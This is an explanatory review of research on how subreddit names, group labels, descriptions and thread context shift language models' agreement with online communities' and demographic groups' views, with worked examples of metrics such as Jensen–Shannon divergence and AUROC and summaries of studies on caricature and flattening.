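# How prompt context and community labels change a language model's match with a community's views

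## Background: what it means for a model to match a community's views

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can answer the same question in the manner of many different groups. Asked how the government should tax legalised marijuana, a model answering as r/Liberal, a left-leaning forum on the discussion site Reddit, may reply that the revenue should pay for public services and health programmes. Answering as r/Conservative, it may reply that high taxes would strengthen the black market. Both replies paraphrase an example in *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, wrote the original replies from samples of fifty comments per forum.

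It is hard to establish whether such replies match what members of r/Conservative think, because nobody keeps a record of their views. Researchers often call this match "alignment", meaning only that a model's output agrees with the views of a target community, most often a subreddit (a topic forum on Reddit). The term does not imply that the model is safe or well behaved.

Such models have several uses. Social scientists would like to question groups that surveys rarely reach. When He and colleagues first posted their questions on the subreddits themselves, moderators removed the posts at once, and some subreddits banned the accounts. Platforms could use a model that recognises what a community values to rank comments or to help moderators promote good ones. *VASTU* (2026), by Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, is a test set built for this purpose from Reddit comments, with labels based on upvotes.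 Other researchers use such models as members of simulated societies. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, argue for assistants that follow community norms as a middle course between one set of values for everybody, which pushes minority norms aside, and a separate model for each user, which costs too much and has too little data.

### Prompts, weights and training

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed while people use it. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers. Chat systems usually divide the prompt into the user's message and a system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions such as "answer as a member of r/Conservative".

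The weights get their first values from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning is any further training that changes them. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies inputs with the desired outputs and adjusts the weights to make those outputs more probable. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on instructions and suitable replies. It turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions, which matters for surveys. Earlier researchers trained GPT-2, an older model, directly on a community's raw posts. He and colleagues point out that the resulting models could continue a post but had trouble with a multiple-choice question.

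In preference tuning, a person or another model marks the better of two replies, and training raises the probability of that reply relative to the other. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this with a separate reward model that scores replies, while direct preference optimisation does not use one.

Training every weight takes a lot of hardware, so many researchers freeze the original weights and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix in the model. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin matrices of width 8 hold about 65,500 in total. When He and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-weight Llama model for their subreddits, full training took around three minutes on four Nvidia H100 chips, and LoRA took about thirty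 seconds on one.

A single expression covers prompting and training alike:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x, c, z)$$

This is the probability that a model with weights θ produces the output y. The input x is the question or post, and c is either a community label (a name such as "r/Conservative") or a community description (a short text on the community's topic or values). The thread context z is the parent post, parent comment or earlier discussion in which x appears. The output y may be an option letter, a verdict on a comment or a whole reply.

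A prompt changes c and z, while training changes θ. If x is the marijuana question, replacing "r/Liberal" with "r/Conservative" in the prompt changes only c. Training one copy of the model on each forum's comments, then asking both copies the question without a label, changes only θ. The two methods might produce similar replies, but the replies would have different origins, because a label alone can only draw on what earlier training stored in the weights about that name. The prompt also includes wording, layout and demonstrations (examples of the community's own statements), which an experimenter must hold constant to measure the effect of c.

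### Four stand-ins for a community's views

A researcher needs a reference to score y against. Four kinds are common, and each is only a proxy for the community's views.

Survey distributions come closest to asking people directly. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with Asian public opinion, gives each respondent's chosen option a probability of 1 and every other option 0, then averages across respondents using the survey's demographic weights. The result is a distribution, such as 60% for and 40% against, that includes the minority view. But pollsters group people by country, age or party, not by subreddit, and people give less candid answers on sensitive subjects or decline to take part.

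Real comments are in the community's own words, and they can be plentiful. He et al. collected 2.2 million from r/Conservative over four years, though only 31,000 from r/Liberal. But comments come only from the users who write them. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) cites a rule of thumb that about 90% of users only read, 9% vote or edit, and 1% contribute new content. Moderators have also removed some comments, and those that remain seldom answer a researcher's exact question.

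Upvotes come from more of a community's members and cost nothing to collect. A Reddit score is upvotes minus downvotes, and researchers convert it in different ways. Goyal and colleagues count a comment as valued if its score is in the top 5% for its subreddit and as not valued if it is below the 70th percentile, and they discard the rest. Lin and Wei want a distribution of upvotes across candidate replies, but the net score doesn't show how many upvotes a reply received. A score of 5 may mean 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes, or 100 and 95. They estimate the hidden counts from the score and the upvote ratio of the whole post, then scale the estimated upvotes to sum to one across the candidate replies. A reply's share of the upvotes is not the share of members who agree with it, since one member can upvote several replies and most members vote on none.

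A worse problem is that votes depend on visibility. In 2013 and 2014, Glenski and Weninger ran a program on Reddit that randomly gave new posts and comments one upvote, one downvote or no vote, and recorded their scores four days later. Among 93,019 posts, an upvote raised the final score by 11% on average and a downvote lowered it by 5%. For comments, an upvote had no significant effect on the average score, while a downvote lowered it by 37%. Because the program assigned the votes at random, differences in the quality of the text can't explain these effects.

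Votes also depend on position and timing. *Consumers and Curators* (2017) found that Reddit users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) compared real votes in mental-health forums with a simulation in which voters arrive evenly and pick at random among the comments already posted. Early comments did better than in the simulation, which already gave them an advantage for being available longer. *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017) found that timing matters more in some subreddits than in others, so an apparent difference in values between communities may partly reflect how long posts stay on the front page. One remedy, from *Talking to the crowd* (2015), is to rank comments only within sets of ten posted consecutively in the same thread.

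A silver label is an answer that another language model attributes to the community and that the researcher then treats as true. The marijuana replies are silver labels. Such labels are cheap (GPT-4o cost He and colleagues about two dollars for five political subreddits) and can be produced for any question. To check them, the team had annotators search the subreddits and answer twenty of the political multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o's answers matched the annotators' 75% of the time for r/Liberal and 55% for r/Conservative, and between 50% and 70% for three diet forums on a shorter set of ten questions. He and colleagues regard this as strong agreement for most subreddits. These rates are well above the 25% expected from guessing, but a model could reproduce every r/Conservative label and still differ from the annotators on nearly half the questions. The researchers also instructed GPT-4o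 to write questions that would draw different answers from different subreddits, which partly explains the contrast between the marijuana replies.

Silver labels of this kind, and any "top answer" taken from votes, also hide dissent. If 55 members in 100 oppose a tax and 45 favour it, the label records only opposition, and a model would get no credit for capturing the views of the other 45. He et al. list this among the limitations of their method.

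### Measuring the match

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer equals the reference answer, so 13 matches in 20 questions give an accuracy of 0.65. This number is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models predict real respondents' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, from their demographic profiles. They compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same demographics. None of the models scored higher than the table's 0.589.

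AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits tasks in which a model scores comments as more or less valued. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen valued comment scores higher than a randomly chosen one from the other class, with ties counting half. Suppose two valued comments score 0.9 and 0.4 and two others score 0.6 and 0.2. The valued comment scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

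Open-ended replies have no single right answer, so researchers use the win rate. A judge compares two models' replies to each post. If the judge prefers model A's reply for 7 posts out of 10, A's win rate is 0.7. The win rate depends on which model A is compared with and on the judge's own idea of the community. Lin and Wei use three language models as judges and take the majority verdict.

Rank correlation measures how closely the model's ordering of options matches the community's. One such measure, Kendall's τ, is the number of pairs that the model and the community order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. If the community ranks three replies A, B, C and the model ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so τ = (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The value ranges from −1 for a reversed ordering to 1 for an identical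 one.

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares whole distributions. With P for the community, Q for the model and M for the average of the two,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

The JSD runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the community splits 60/40 and the model always chooses the majority side (100/0), M is 80/20 and the JSD is about 0.24, even though the model has the majority answer right. Some researchers report the square root instead, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is about 0.49 in this example. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) does this for questions whose options have no natural order. JSD also ignores the order of the options, so moving votes from "strongly agree" to "agree" changes it as much as moving them to "strongly disagree". For this reason,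 *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers the Wasserstein distance, which increases more when votes move farther along the scale.

### Aggregate match, item-level match and caricature

Aggregate match means agreement with a community's overall profile, while item-level match means agreement on each post or question. A good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. For example, if a community approves five posts out of ten and a model approves the other five, the model matches the community's approval rate exactly but is wrong about every post.

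Improving a model's predictions of individual members can worsen its match with the community's overall distribution of answers, and vice versa. In the 60/40 community, a model that always predicts the majority answer is right about 60% of the members but gets the distribution badly wrong. A model that predicts the majority answer at random 60% of the time gets the distribution right, but is correct for only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the members. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found this trade-off in practice. Adding a fuller personal profile to the prompt improved individual predictions on an immigration question but moved the population totals further from the truth. On a question about media, the reverse happened.

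When Chen and colleagues asked their models for a probability per option, the pooled answers came within a JSD of 0.011 to 0.023 of the American respondents' answers, close to a perfect aggregate match. Yet the same models could not beat a lookup table at predicting individuals' answers. Simulated survey means can also match the population's while the answers vary much too little, as Bisbee and colleagues found in work summarised by *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026).

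The main worry about such imitation is caricature, where members of a simulated group hold its typical views far more uniformly, or more extremely, than real members do. Chen and colleagues measured caricature as the share of variation in answers that a person's group accounts for. Political views account for about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to about 67% in the models. For attitudes to gender roles, the share was roughly 10% among people and 60% to 69% in the models. Larger models did no better than small ones. Caricature can also spread from single replies to a whole simulation. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) placed artificial personas in a simulated social network and found that the instructions describing each persona, more than demographic labels alone, drove the network towards polarisation.

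A model can have a low JSD and still exaggerate the differences between communities. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) took real survey answers from many countries and increased each country's difference from the average by 50%. The measured divergence between countries rose to 231–254% of its true size, yet the JSD from the real answers was only 0.6–3.9% of what language models typically show. Shrinking the differences was almost as hard to detect. On the World Values Survey, moving every country 20% of the way to the average left 62% of the real divergence and added a JSD of only 0.5% of the typical model's. To detect caricature, an evaluator therefore has to measure the gap between communities directly and check whether the simulated r/Liberal and r/Conservative differ more than the real ones do.

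## Naming or describing the community in the prompt

A community's name alone can move a model towards that community's views. The name "r/Conservative" contains no facts about marijuana taxes, for example, so its effect on a model's answers about them depends on which opinions appeared near the name most often in pretraining.

### How a name changes an answer

One account of this effect extends a theory that Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They wanted to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. In their theory, every pretraining document has a hidden "concept" that runs through all its sentences,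 such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. To predict the next word well, a model must infer the concept from the words so far, and it makes the same inference when it reads a prompt.

If the hidden concept is a view, v, the theory carries over to community labels. With the weights and the thread context held constant, the probability of an answer y to a question x under a label c is

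$$p(y \mid x, c) = \sum_v p(y \mid x, v)\, p(v \mid x, c).$$

The first factor is the probability that someone with view v gives answer y. The second is the weight the model puts on that view after reading the question and the label. The formula assumes that the label affects the answer only through the view. By Bayes' rule, the weight is proportional to p(c | x, v) p(v | x), so a label adds weight to the views it accompanied most often in pretraining.

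Suppose the question is whether a state should tax marijuana heavily, and there are only two views. People with the "services" view want revenue for public programmes and answer yes 90% of the time. People with the "black market" view worry about illegal sellers and answer yes 20% of the time. Without a label, the model weights the two views equally, so the probability of yes is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If "r/Conservative" appeared nine times as often with the black-market view as with the services view, adding that label changes the weights to 0.1 for services and 0.9 for black market. The probability of yes falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. If "r/Liberal" has the opposite pattern, the probability under that label is 0.83.

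The theory's guarantee of a good result no longer holds when a name replaces the examples. Xie and colleagues proved that, as examples accumulate, the model's top answer becomes the best one for the concept the examples share. The proof requires each example to provide enough evidence about the concept to outweigh the error from joining unrelated examples, which natural documents rarely do. The evidence from each example multiplies, so if each is three times as probable under the right concept as under the wrong one, five examples give odds of 243 to 1. A name is a single short clue, so the model may still give the wrong views much of their original weight.

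Researchers also dispute whether real models are Bayesian. Xie and colleagues tested their theory on small models and artificial text, and *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) lists several later papers that develop the Bayesian interpretation. But *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, under which a forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to hold after seeing more data. A Bayesian forecaster satisfies this property whenever the order of the data doesn't matter. The formula is therefore better treated as an approximate description of what labels do than as an established mechanism.

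### How a name can mislead

The formula, though approximate, shows how a label can fail to change the answer. If the model has seen too little text containing the name, as with a small or new forum, the label is equally probable under both views. The weights then stay at 0.5 each and the answer stays at 0.55, as if the prompt contained no name.

What the model learned about the community may also be out of date. If the share of r/Conservative members with the services view has risen from 10% to 40% since the model's pretraining, the correct probability of yes is now 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. The model still gives 0.27, because the prompt contains no information about the change.

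Finally, the model's picture of the community may be a stereotype. The weights depend on how often the name and the view occur together in text, and outsiders write some of that text. If 10% of members hold the services view but it appears with the name only 1% of the time, the model gives 0.21 where the members would give 0.27. A stereotype can also distort the other factor in the formula, for example if the model predicts that everyone with the black-market view opposes every tax.

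An unfamiliar community name is easy to detect because adding it to the prompt hardly changes the model's answer. An outdated or stereotyped picture of the community is harder to detect because adding the name does change the answer, often in the expected direction. Researchers need recent data from the community's members to find this error.

### A test on 207 subreddits

In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) compared simulated comments with real ones. They collected Reddit posts from 2020 that mentioned the coronavirus, linked to a news article and drew at least ten comments. From each post they kept up to five of the most upvoted direct replies. Their test set has 9,947 comments on 2,166 articles from 207 subreddits.

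Two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each wrote one comment per post under each of three prompts. The plain prompt contained the headline, the first 500 characters of the article and a request for a comment that a Reddit user might write. The name prompt added the subreddit's name and an instruction to write as a member. The long prompt also included the subreddit's description of itself and an instruction to analyse the community and the news step by step before writing.

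GPT-5 then described the tone of every comment, real or simulated, in one adjective, such as "sarcastic" or "hopeful". The researchers sorted 362 such adjectives into positive, negative and neutral or mixed attitudes. Human annotators checked a sample of 207 labels and accepted nearly all of them. But GPT-5 was given the subreddit's name while labelling, so its associations with the community may have influenced the labels of both real and simulated comments and made the two look more similar than they are.

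Wen and colleagues calculated each subreddit's average attitude and how much its attitudes varied, then checked whether the simulated comments ranked the 207 subreddits in the right order. Adding the subreddit's name to the prompt improved the ranking for both models, especially for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The long prompt improved it further for Gemini 2.5 Pro but slightly worsened it for 3.1 Pro. Differences in tone between pairs of simulated subreddits also moved closer to the real differences.

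The results were much weaker on single posts. In the table below, the attitude hit rate is the share of simulated comments with the same attitude as the community's real reaction. A simulated comment matches in tone if its adjective is the same as that of at least one real comment on the post.

| Source of the comment | Attitude hit rate | Tone match | Share sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain prompt | 0.63 | 0.36 | 37.3% |
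| Gemini 2.5 Pro, name prompt | 0.62 | 0.35 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, long prompt | 0.60 | 0.31 | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain prompt | 0.59 | 0.31 | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, name prompt | 0.63 | 0.34 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 0.62 | 0.31 | 22.5% |
| Tone chosen at random | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| Most upvoted real comment | 0.68 | 1.00 | 23.6% |

Wen and colleagues describe this as a collapse of the community-level gains. That description fits Gemini 2.5 Pro better than 3.1 Pro, whose hit rate rose by four points when the prompt included the community's name. The post-by-post rank correlation between 3.1 Pro's simulated attitudes and the real ones also rose, from 0.13 to 0.34. They attribute this to 3.1 Pro's unusually poor results with the plain prompt, with which 2.5 Pro already scored 0.63. There was also little room to improve, because even the most upvoted real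 comment had a hit rate of 0.68.

The rise in correlation is weak evidence that the model became better at judging particular articles. If the calculation pools posts from all the subreddits, a model that has learned only which subreddits are gloomier will score higher, even if it can't predict which articles upset their members.

### Why the profile can improve while single predictions do not

Suppose one subreddit reacts negatively to eight of ten articles and another to four of ten. A model that is given no community label and reacts negatively to every article is right 12 times out of 20, but it makes the two communities look identical.

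Suppose the model is now given the names and has learned how negative each community is, but not what each is negative about. It writes eight negative reactions for the first subreddit and four for the second, and assigns them to articles at random. On average, 6.8 of its 10 reactions will be correct in the first subreddit (10 × (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2)) and 5.2 of 10 in the second (10 × (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6)). The total is again 12 in 20, even though the model now matches each subreddit's share of negative reactions exactly.

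The weight this model has learned for each view depends on the label but not on the article. Predicting a reaction requires p(v | x, c), which can change from one article to the next within the same community. A member of a cheerful forum may still be angry about a particular hospital closure. Wen and colleagues give an example in which the model followed surface hints about the community, but the real members were more negative and realistic.

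The long prompt also brought the models' overall rate of sarcasm close to that of the real comments, but the models didn't put sarcasm under the right articles more often. GPT-5 labelled 22.2% of the real comments sarcastic. Both models' rates fell from more than 35% with the plain prompt to within half a percentage point of that figure with the long one. Their tone matches did not improve, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.36 to 0.31.

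However, the scoring method may account for part of that fall. A simulated comment counts as a match if it shares its tone with any of up to five real ones. If sarcasm were spread evenly over the posts, about two-thirds of them would have at least one sarcastic comment, so a sarcastic reply to almost any post would be likely to match. A model that becomes less sarcastic loses some of these matches, whether or not it understands the community better.

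The effect of adding the name also varied across communities. When Wen and colleagues scored tone by groups of synonyms, adding the name to Gemini 3.1 Pro's prompt improved the match for 95 subreddits and worsened it for 75. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 79 improved and 85 worsened. Which communities a name helps can't be determined from these counts, because each subreddit has only about ten or eleven posts, with one simulated comment per post, and a single chance match moves its score by nearly ten percentage points. If all the subreddits that changed were equally likely to improve or worsen, a split at least as uneven as 95 to 75 would occur about one time in seven.

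The pattern was clearer when the long prompt replaced the name prompt. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the match improved for 59 subreddits and worsened for 93. With 3.1 Pro, it improved for 53 and worsened for 86. Splits this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, although the drop in sarcasm may account for some of the worse matches. The long prompt added a description of the community, an instruction to reason, and the fact that the news came from 2020, so the experiment can't show which of these was responsible. Isolating the effect of the description would require a fourth prompt with the name and description but no reasoning instruction or date.

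The age of the comments complicates all of these results because both models are several years newer. Their pretraining may have included some of the threads, which would make the task easier. It certainly could have included later text about the pandemic and the same subreddits. In that case, a model's information about a community would be too recent, and it might respond to a March 2020 headline with attitudes from 2023.

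### Labels for demographic groups and countries

Researchers tested labels on demographic groups before subreddits. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to test whether they could steer the models of the time towards the views of 22 groups, such as Republicans or Jewish Americans. They gave the label in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biographical statement, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. For each question they kept whichever version worked best, which makes steering look more effective than it would be for a real user, who couldn't know in advance which version to choose.

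The improvements were modest. Most models moved closer to the named group, but by similar amounts for all groups, so the groups they had matched poorly still lagged behind the others. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2022 or earlier. Researchers have since studied why a label improves the match for one group and not another.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) had 23 open-weight models rate the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments on five-point scales. It compared each model's distribution of ratings with that of human annotators from a given group, first without a label in the prompt and then with one such as "Black" or "woman". The similarity score is based on the Wasserstein distance and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

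The tests covered 11 base models, which have had only pretraining, and 12 instruction-tuned models. Community labels improved the match for 10 of the base models. Among the instruction-tuned models, labels helped five, made no difference to two and hurt five. The average effect for tuned models was close to zero, but labels moved these models closer to white annotators and to men, and further from Black and Asian annotators and from women.

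Similarity fell most for offensiveness ratings. Telling a tuned model to answer as a Black annotator lowered its similarity to real Black annotators by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30% of the model's ratings one step further from theirs. For Black women, the drop was 0.087. Larger models matched annotators better overall, but labels helped them no more than they helped small models.

Occhipinti and colleagues compared how much each label shifted a model's average rating with how much that group's ratings really differed from the average for all annotators. The mismatches were the kind that a stereotype would produce. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than average, and the label raised the tuned models' ratings by 0.080, which was the right direction but about 50% too much. Women differed from the average by only 0.003, yet the label "woman"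 raised the ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators rated emails 0.027 less polite than average, but the label "Asian" made the models' ratings 0.029 more polite.

A label can also improve the match for reasons unrelated to the group, so a better score alone doesn't show that the model has adopted the group's perspective. All the models tended to rate emails as less polite than people did, and labels tended to raise the ratings, which brought them closer to those of most groups. But only 5 of 11 labels moved the ratings in the direction in which the named group differed from the average.

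National labels are more like subreddit names, since each refers to one community that people have written a lot about. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026), two small open-weight models answered 42 questions from the European Social Survey in the role of real respondents from 30 countries. When the prompt gave only a person's gender, age and year of birth, the simulated and real country averages had a median correlation of −0.03 across questions. Adding the country's name raised the median correlation to 0.52. The name alone also produced 0.52, and fuller profiles brought no consistent gain.

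Predictions of individuals hardly improved. Within a country, the median correlation between simulated and real answers never exceeded 0.028 in the main experiment. An ordinary regression on five demographic facts reached 0.210, so the profiles contained usable information. When Wang repeated a run, almost all the variation between simulated people from the same country was random noise. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports a similar result for the World Values Survey. Simulated averages were moderately faithful, but simulated respondents' answers overlapped with those of their real counterparts only about 40% of the time.

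Wang concludes that a country's name works as a single assumption about everyone who lives there. A wrong name lowered the match below that of a prompt with no name, so the name did matter. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model has accurate knowledge of a country or relies on a stereotype that happens to put countries in roughly the right order. The gain is also less impressive because averaging the survey results of a country's neighbours, with no language model, ranked the countries about as well and came closer to the true averages on 41 of the 42 questions.

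For both countries and subreddits, naming the community helped the models reproduce differences between communities much more than differences within one. This held even though Wang tested models with seven and eight billion weights on multiple-choice questions, while Wen and colleagues tested two of Google's flagship models on free-form comments.

### Do labels flatten the groups they name?

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) make the best-known objection to identity labels in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They argue that labels misportray groups, flatten them, and encourage people to treat identity as a fixed trait that explains what a person thinks. They compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 American identities, using open-ended questions such as what it is like to be a woman in America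 today.

A model misportrays a group when it sounds more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. This can happen because online text seldom states who wrote it, and when it does mention an identity, the writer may well be an outsider. To test for this, researchers asked some participants to answer as themselves and others to answer as members of a different group. When models answered questions about life in America as a person with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. For a non-binary person, this was true in 16 of 24. In one reply about immigration, GPT-4 attributed a blind person's opinions to not being able to see the border.

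Flattening is the kind of caricature in which a model's answers for a group are too alike. Almost every model gave less varied answers than people did on almost every measure. When Wang and colleagues sorted 100 answers per group into five categories, the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. Making GPT-4's word choices more random did not solve the problem, because its text became incoherent before its opinions became as varied as people's.

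Wang and colleagues trace flattening to cross-entropy, the standard training objective, which they say rewards a model for the more likely answer. This is the weakest step in their argument. Suppose 60% of a community answers yes and the model gives yes a probability of q. Its average loss is

$$-0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at q = 0.6. There the loss is 0.67, whereas a model that gives yes a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 1.85. The objective therefore penalises a model for ignoring the minority. A real model may still fall short of the optimum, especially for groups with little text, but the objective itself does not call for flattening.

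Later training is a more likely cause of the flattening. Santurkar and colleagues found that a model tuned on human feedback typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Occhipinti and colleagues measured how evenly models spread probability over five ratings, on a scale from 0 (all on one rating) to 1 (an even spread). Base models averaged 0.92 and instruction-tuned models 0.27. Labels also brought the base models closer to every demographic group, so naming a group does not inevitably cause flattening or harm minorities.

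That reply has limits. An almost even spread isn't the same as the community's real spread. Some of the base models' gains also probably came from a general correction. Without labels, these models overrated how offensive comments were, and most labels lowered their ratings whichever group the label named. And most people use tuned models, so a defect that tuning introduces still affects them.

The problem is also partly that the label contains so little information. Wang cites work by Park and colleagues in which models received people's own interviews or survey answers instead of a demographic label. The models reproduced those people's answers 82% to 86% as consistently as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. This suggests that models can represent differences between individuals when the prompt contains enough information about them. A one-word label provides the same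 information for every simulated member, so any differences between them must come from chance.

Misportrayal may be less of a problem for subreddits than for demographic groups. A comment on r/Conservative appears on a page that carries the forum's name, so the label appears with members' own writing far more often than "blind person" appears with writing by blind people. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that this matters when they replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, which are more likely to appear beside a person's own text. The answers usually moved closer to those of real Black participants. But outsiders also write about r/Conservative, and the benefit depends on whether the pretraining data kept the forum's name attached to its comments. Wen and colleagues collected no imitations by outsiders, so their results can't show whether the models had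 learned to write like members or like outsiders imitating them.

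## Adding the post, the thread and the author's history

A community label is the same for every comment in a forum, so it can't help a model choose between two comments whose value depends on what they reply to. Thread context can help because it contains the question a comment answers, the points other people have already made, and the remark needed to understand a joke.

Suppose a member of r/personalfinance, a forum for advice about money, writes "Pay off the credit card first." This reply is useful if the parent commenter asked whether to invest $5,000 or pay off a card that charges 24% interest, but redundant if the parent commenter already recommended paying off the card. The comment x and the label c are the same in both cases, and only the thread context z differs.

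Say that members approve of the reply 60% of the time under the first parent and 10% of the time under the second. A model that can't see the parent has to average over the parents that such a comment might have:

$$p(y \mid x, c) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, c, z)\, p(z \mid x, c).$$

If a quarter of these comments answer a question and the rest repeat advice, the best estimate for either kind is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.225. This is right on average, but it ranks the useful reply and the redundant one equally, and knowing more about r/personalfinance wouldn't change that.

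People use the surrounding conversation when they judge comments, but a model may not. Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2020) found that many labels for toxic language changed when annotators saw the context. They found no evidence that context improved the classifiers of the time, according to *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021).

### A test with and without the parent comment

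The most direct recent test comes from Goyal and colleagues, whose VASTU benchmark contains 75,000 comments posted to 15 subreddits between May 2016 and February 2017. There are three subreddits each for gaming, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. Each subreddit contributes 2,500 valued comments (the top 5% by score) and 2,500 others (below the 70th percentile). The team kept a fifth of the data for testing.

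They compared four kinds of model:

- Logistic regression and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, used numerical features of each comment, such as politeness, toxicity and readability.
- Encoders such as BERT and ModernBERT are small language models that turn a text into numbers for a classifier instead of writing replies. The team fine-tuned them on the comments and added the numerical features.
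- GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, all from OpenAI, received only prompts.
- Gemma-3-4B from Google and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba, with about four billion weights each, received a separate LoRA adapter for each subreddit.

The basic prompt gave the subreddit's name and description, then the comment, and asked whether the comment would rank in the top 5% by upvotes there. The model had to answer HIGH or LOW. To measure the effect of context, Goyal and colleagues also ran a version without the community information and another that added the preceding comment. The table gives AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

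| Model | Comment only | Plus community | Plus parent comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

For the fine-tuned Gemma, the parent comment mattered far more than the community's name and description. The small effect of the name is unsurprising, because each adapter was trained on only one subreddit, so the name never varied and couldn't help separate that subreddit's good comments from its bad ones.

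GPT-4o's smaller gains, from 0.58 to 0.61 to 0.62, are hard to interpret because they are no larger than the variation between tests of what appears to be the same prompt. The prompt with community information scores 0.61 in this test, 0.58 in the comparison of prompting strategies and 0.60 in a test of different vote cut-offs.

Gemma's gain of 0.05 is easier to distinguish from noise, but it may not come entirely from judging better what fits the conversation. Votes depend on visibility, and a model can infer from the parent comment how deep in the thread a reply sits or how much attention the topic drew. A control could replace the true parent with another from the same subreddit at a similar depth. If the gain remained, it would not be coming from the true parent's content.

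ModernBERT, trained separately on each subreddit, scored highest at 0.74, even though its input was only the comment and the comment's numerical features. Training on a single community's votes therefore more than made up for the missing parent comment. Separate training also scored higher than pooled training, by 0.04 for logistic regression but only 0.01 for a fully fine-tuned BERT.

### Prompting strategies and their errors

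Goyal and colleagues tried four prompts on each OpenAI model. The first was the basic prompt, and the second asked for step-by-step reasoning about what the community values. The third included three labelled comments from the same subreddit, and the fourth listed the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, such as security and benevolence. Each cell below gives AUROC, then F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the valued comments and is right more often when it answers HIGH.

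| Model | Basic | Step by step | Three examples | List of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 / 0.38 | 0.55 / 0.39 | 0.56 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.56 / 0.40 | 0.60 / 0.42 | 0.60 / 0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 / 0.20 | 0.55 / 0.37 | 0.53 / 0.22 | 0.57 / 0.38 |

No prompt raised a model's AUROC above 0.60. DialogRPT, an older model trained to predict Reddit scores in general, reached 0.59 without any adjustment. Ranking the least offensive comments highest gave an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The team says that step-by-step reasoning helped none of the models, but GPT-5-mini's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.55.

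The main fault was caution. With basic prompts, Goyal and colleagues report, off-the-shelf models rejected more than 80% of the comments that communities had valued. Asking for reasoning or listing the values cut this false-negative rate by nearly 30 percentage points. To find out what went wrong, they read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes together with the reasons it gave, and identified six types of error:

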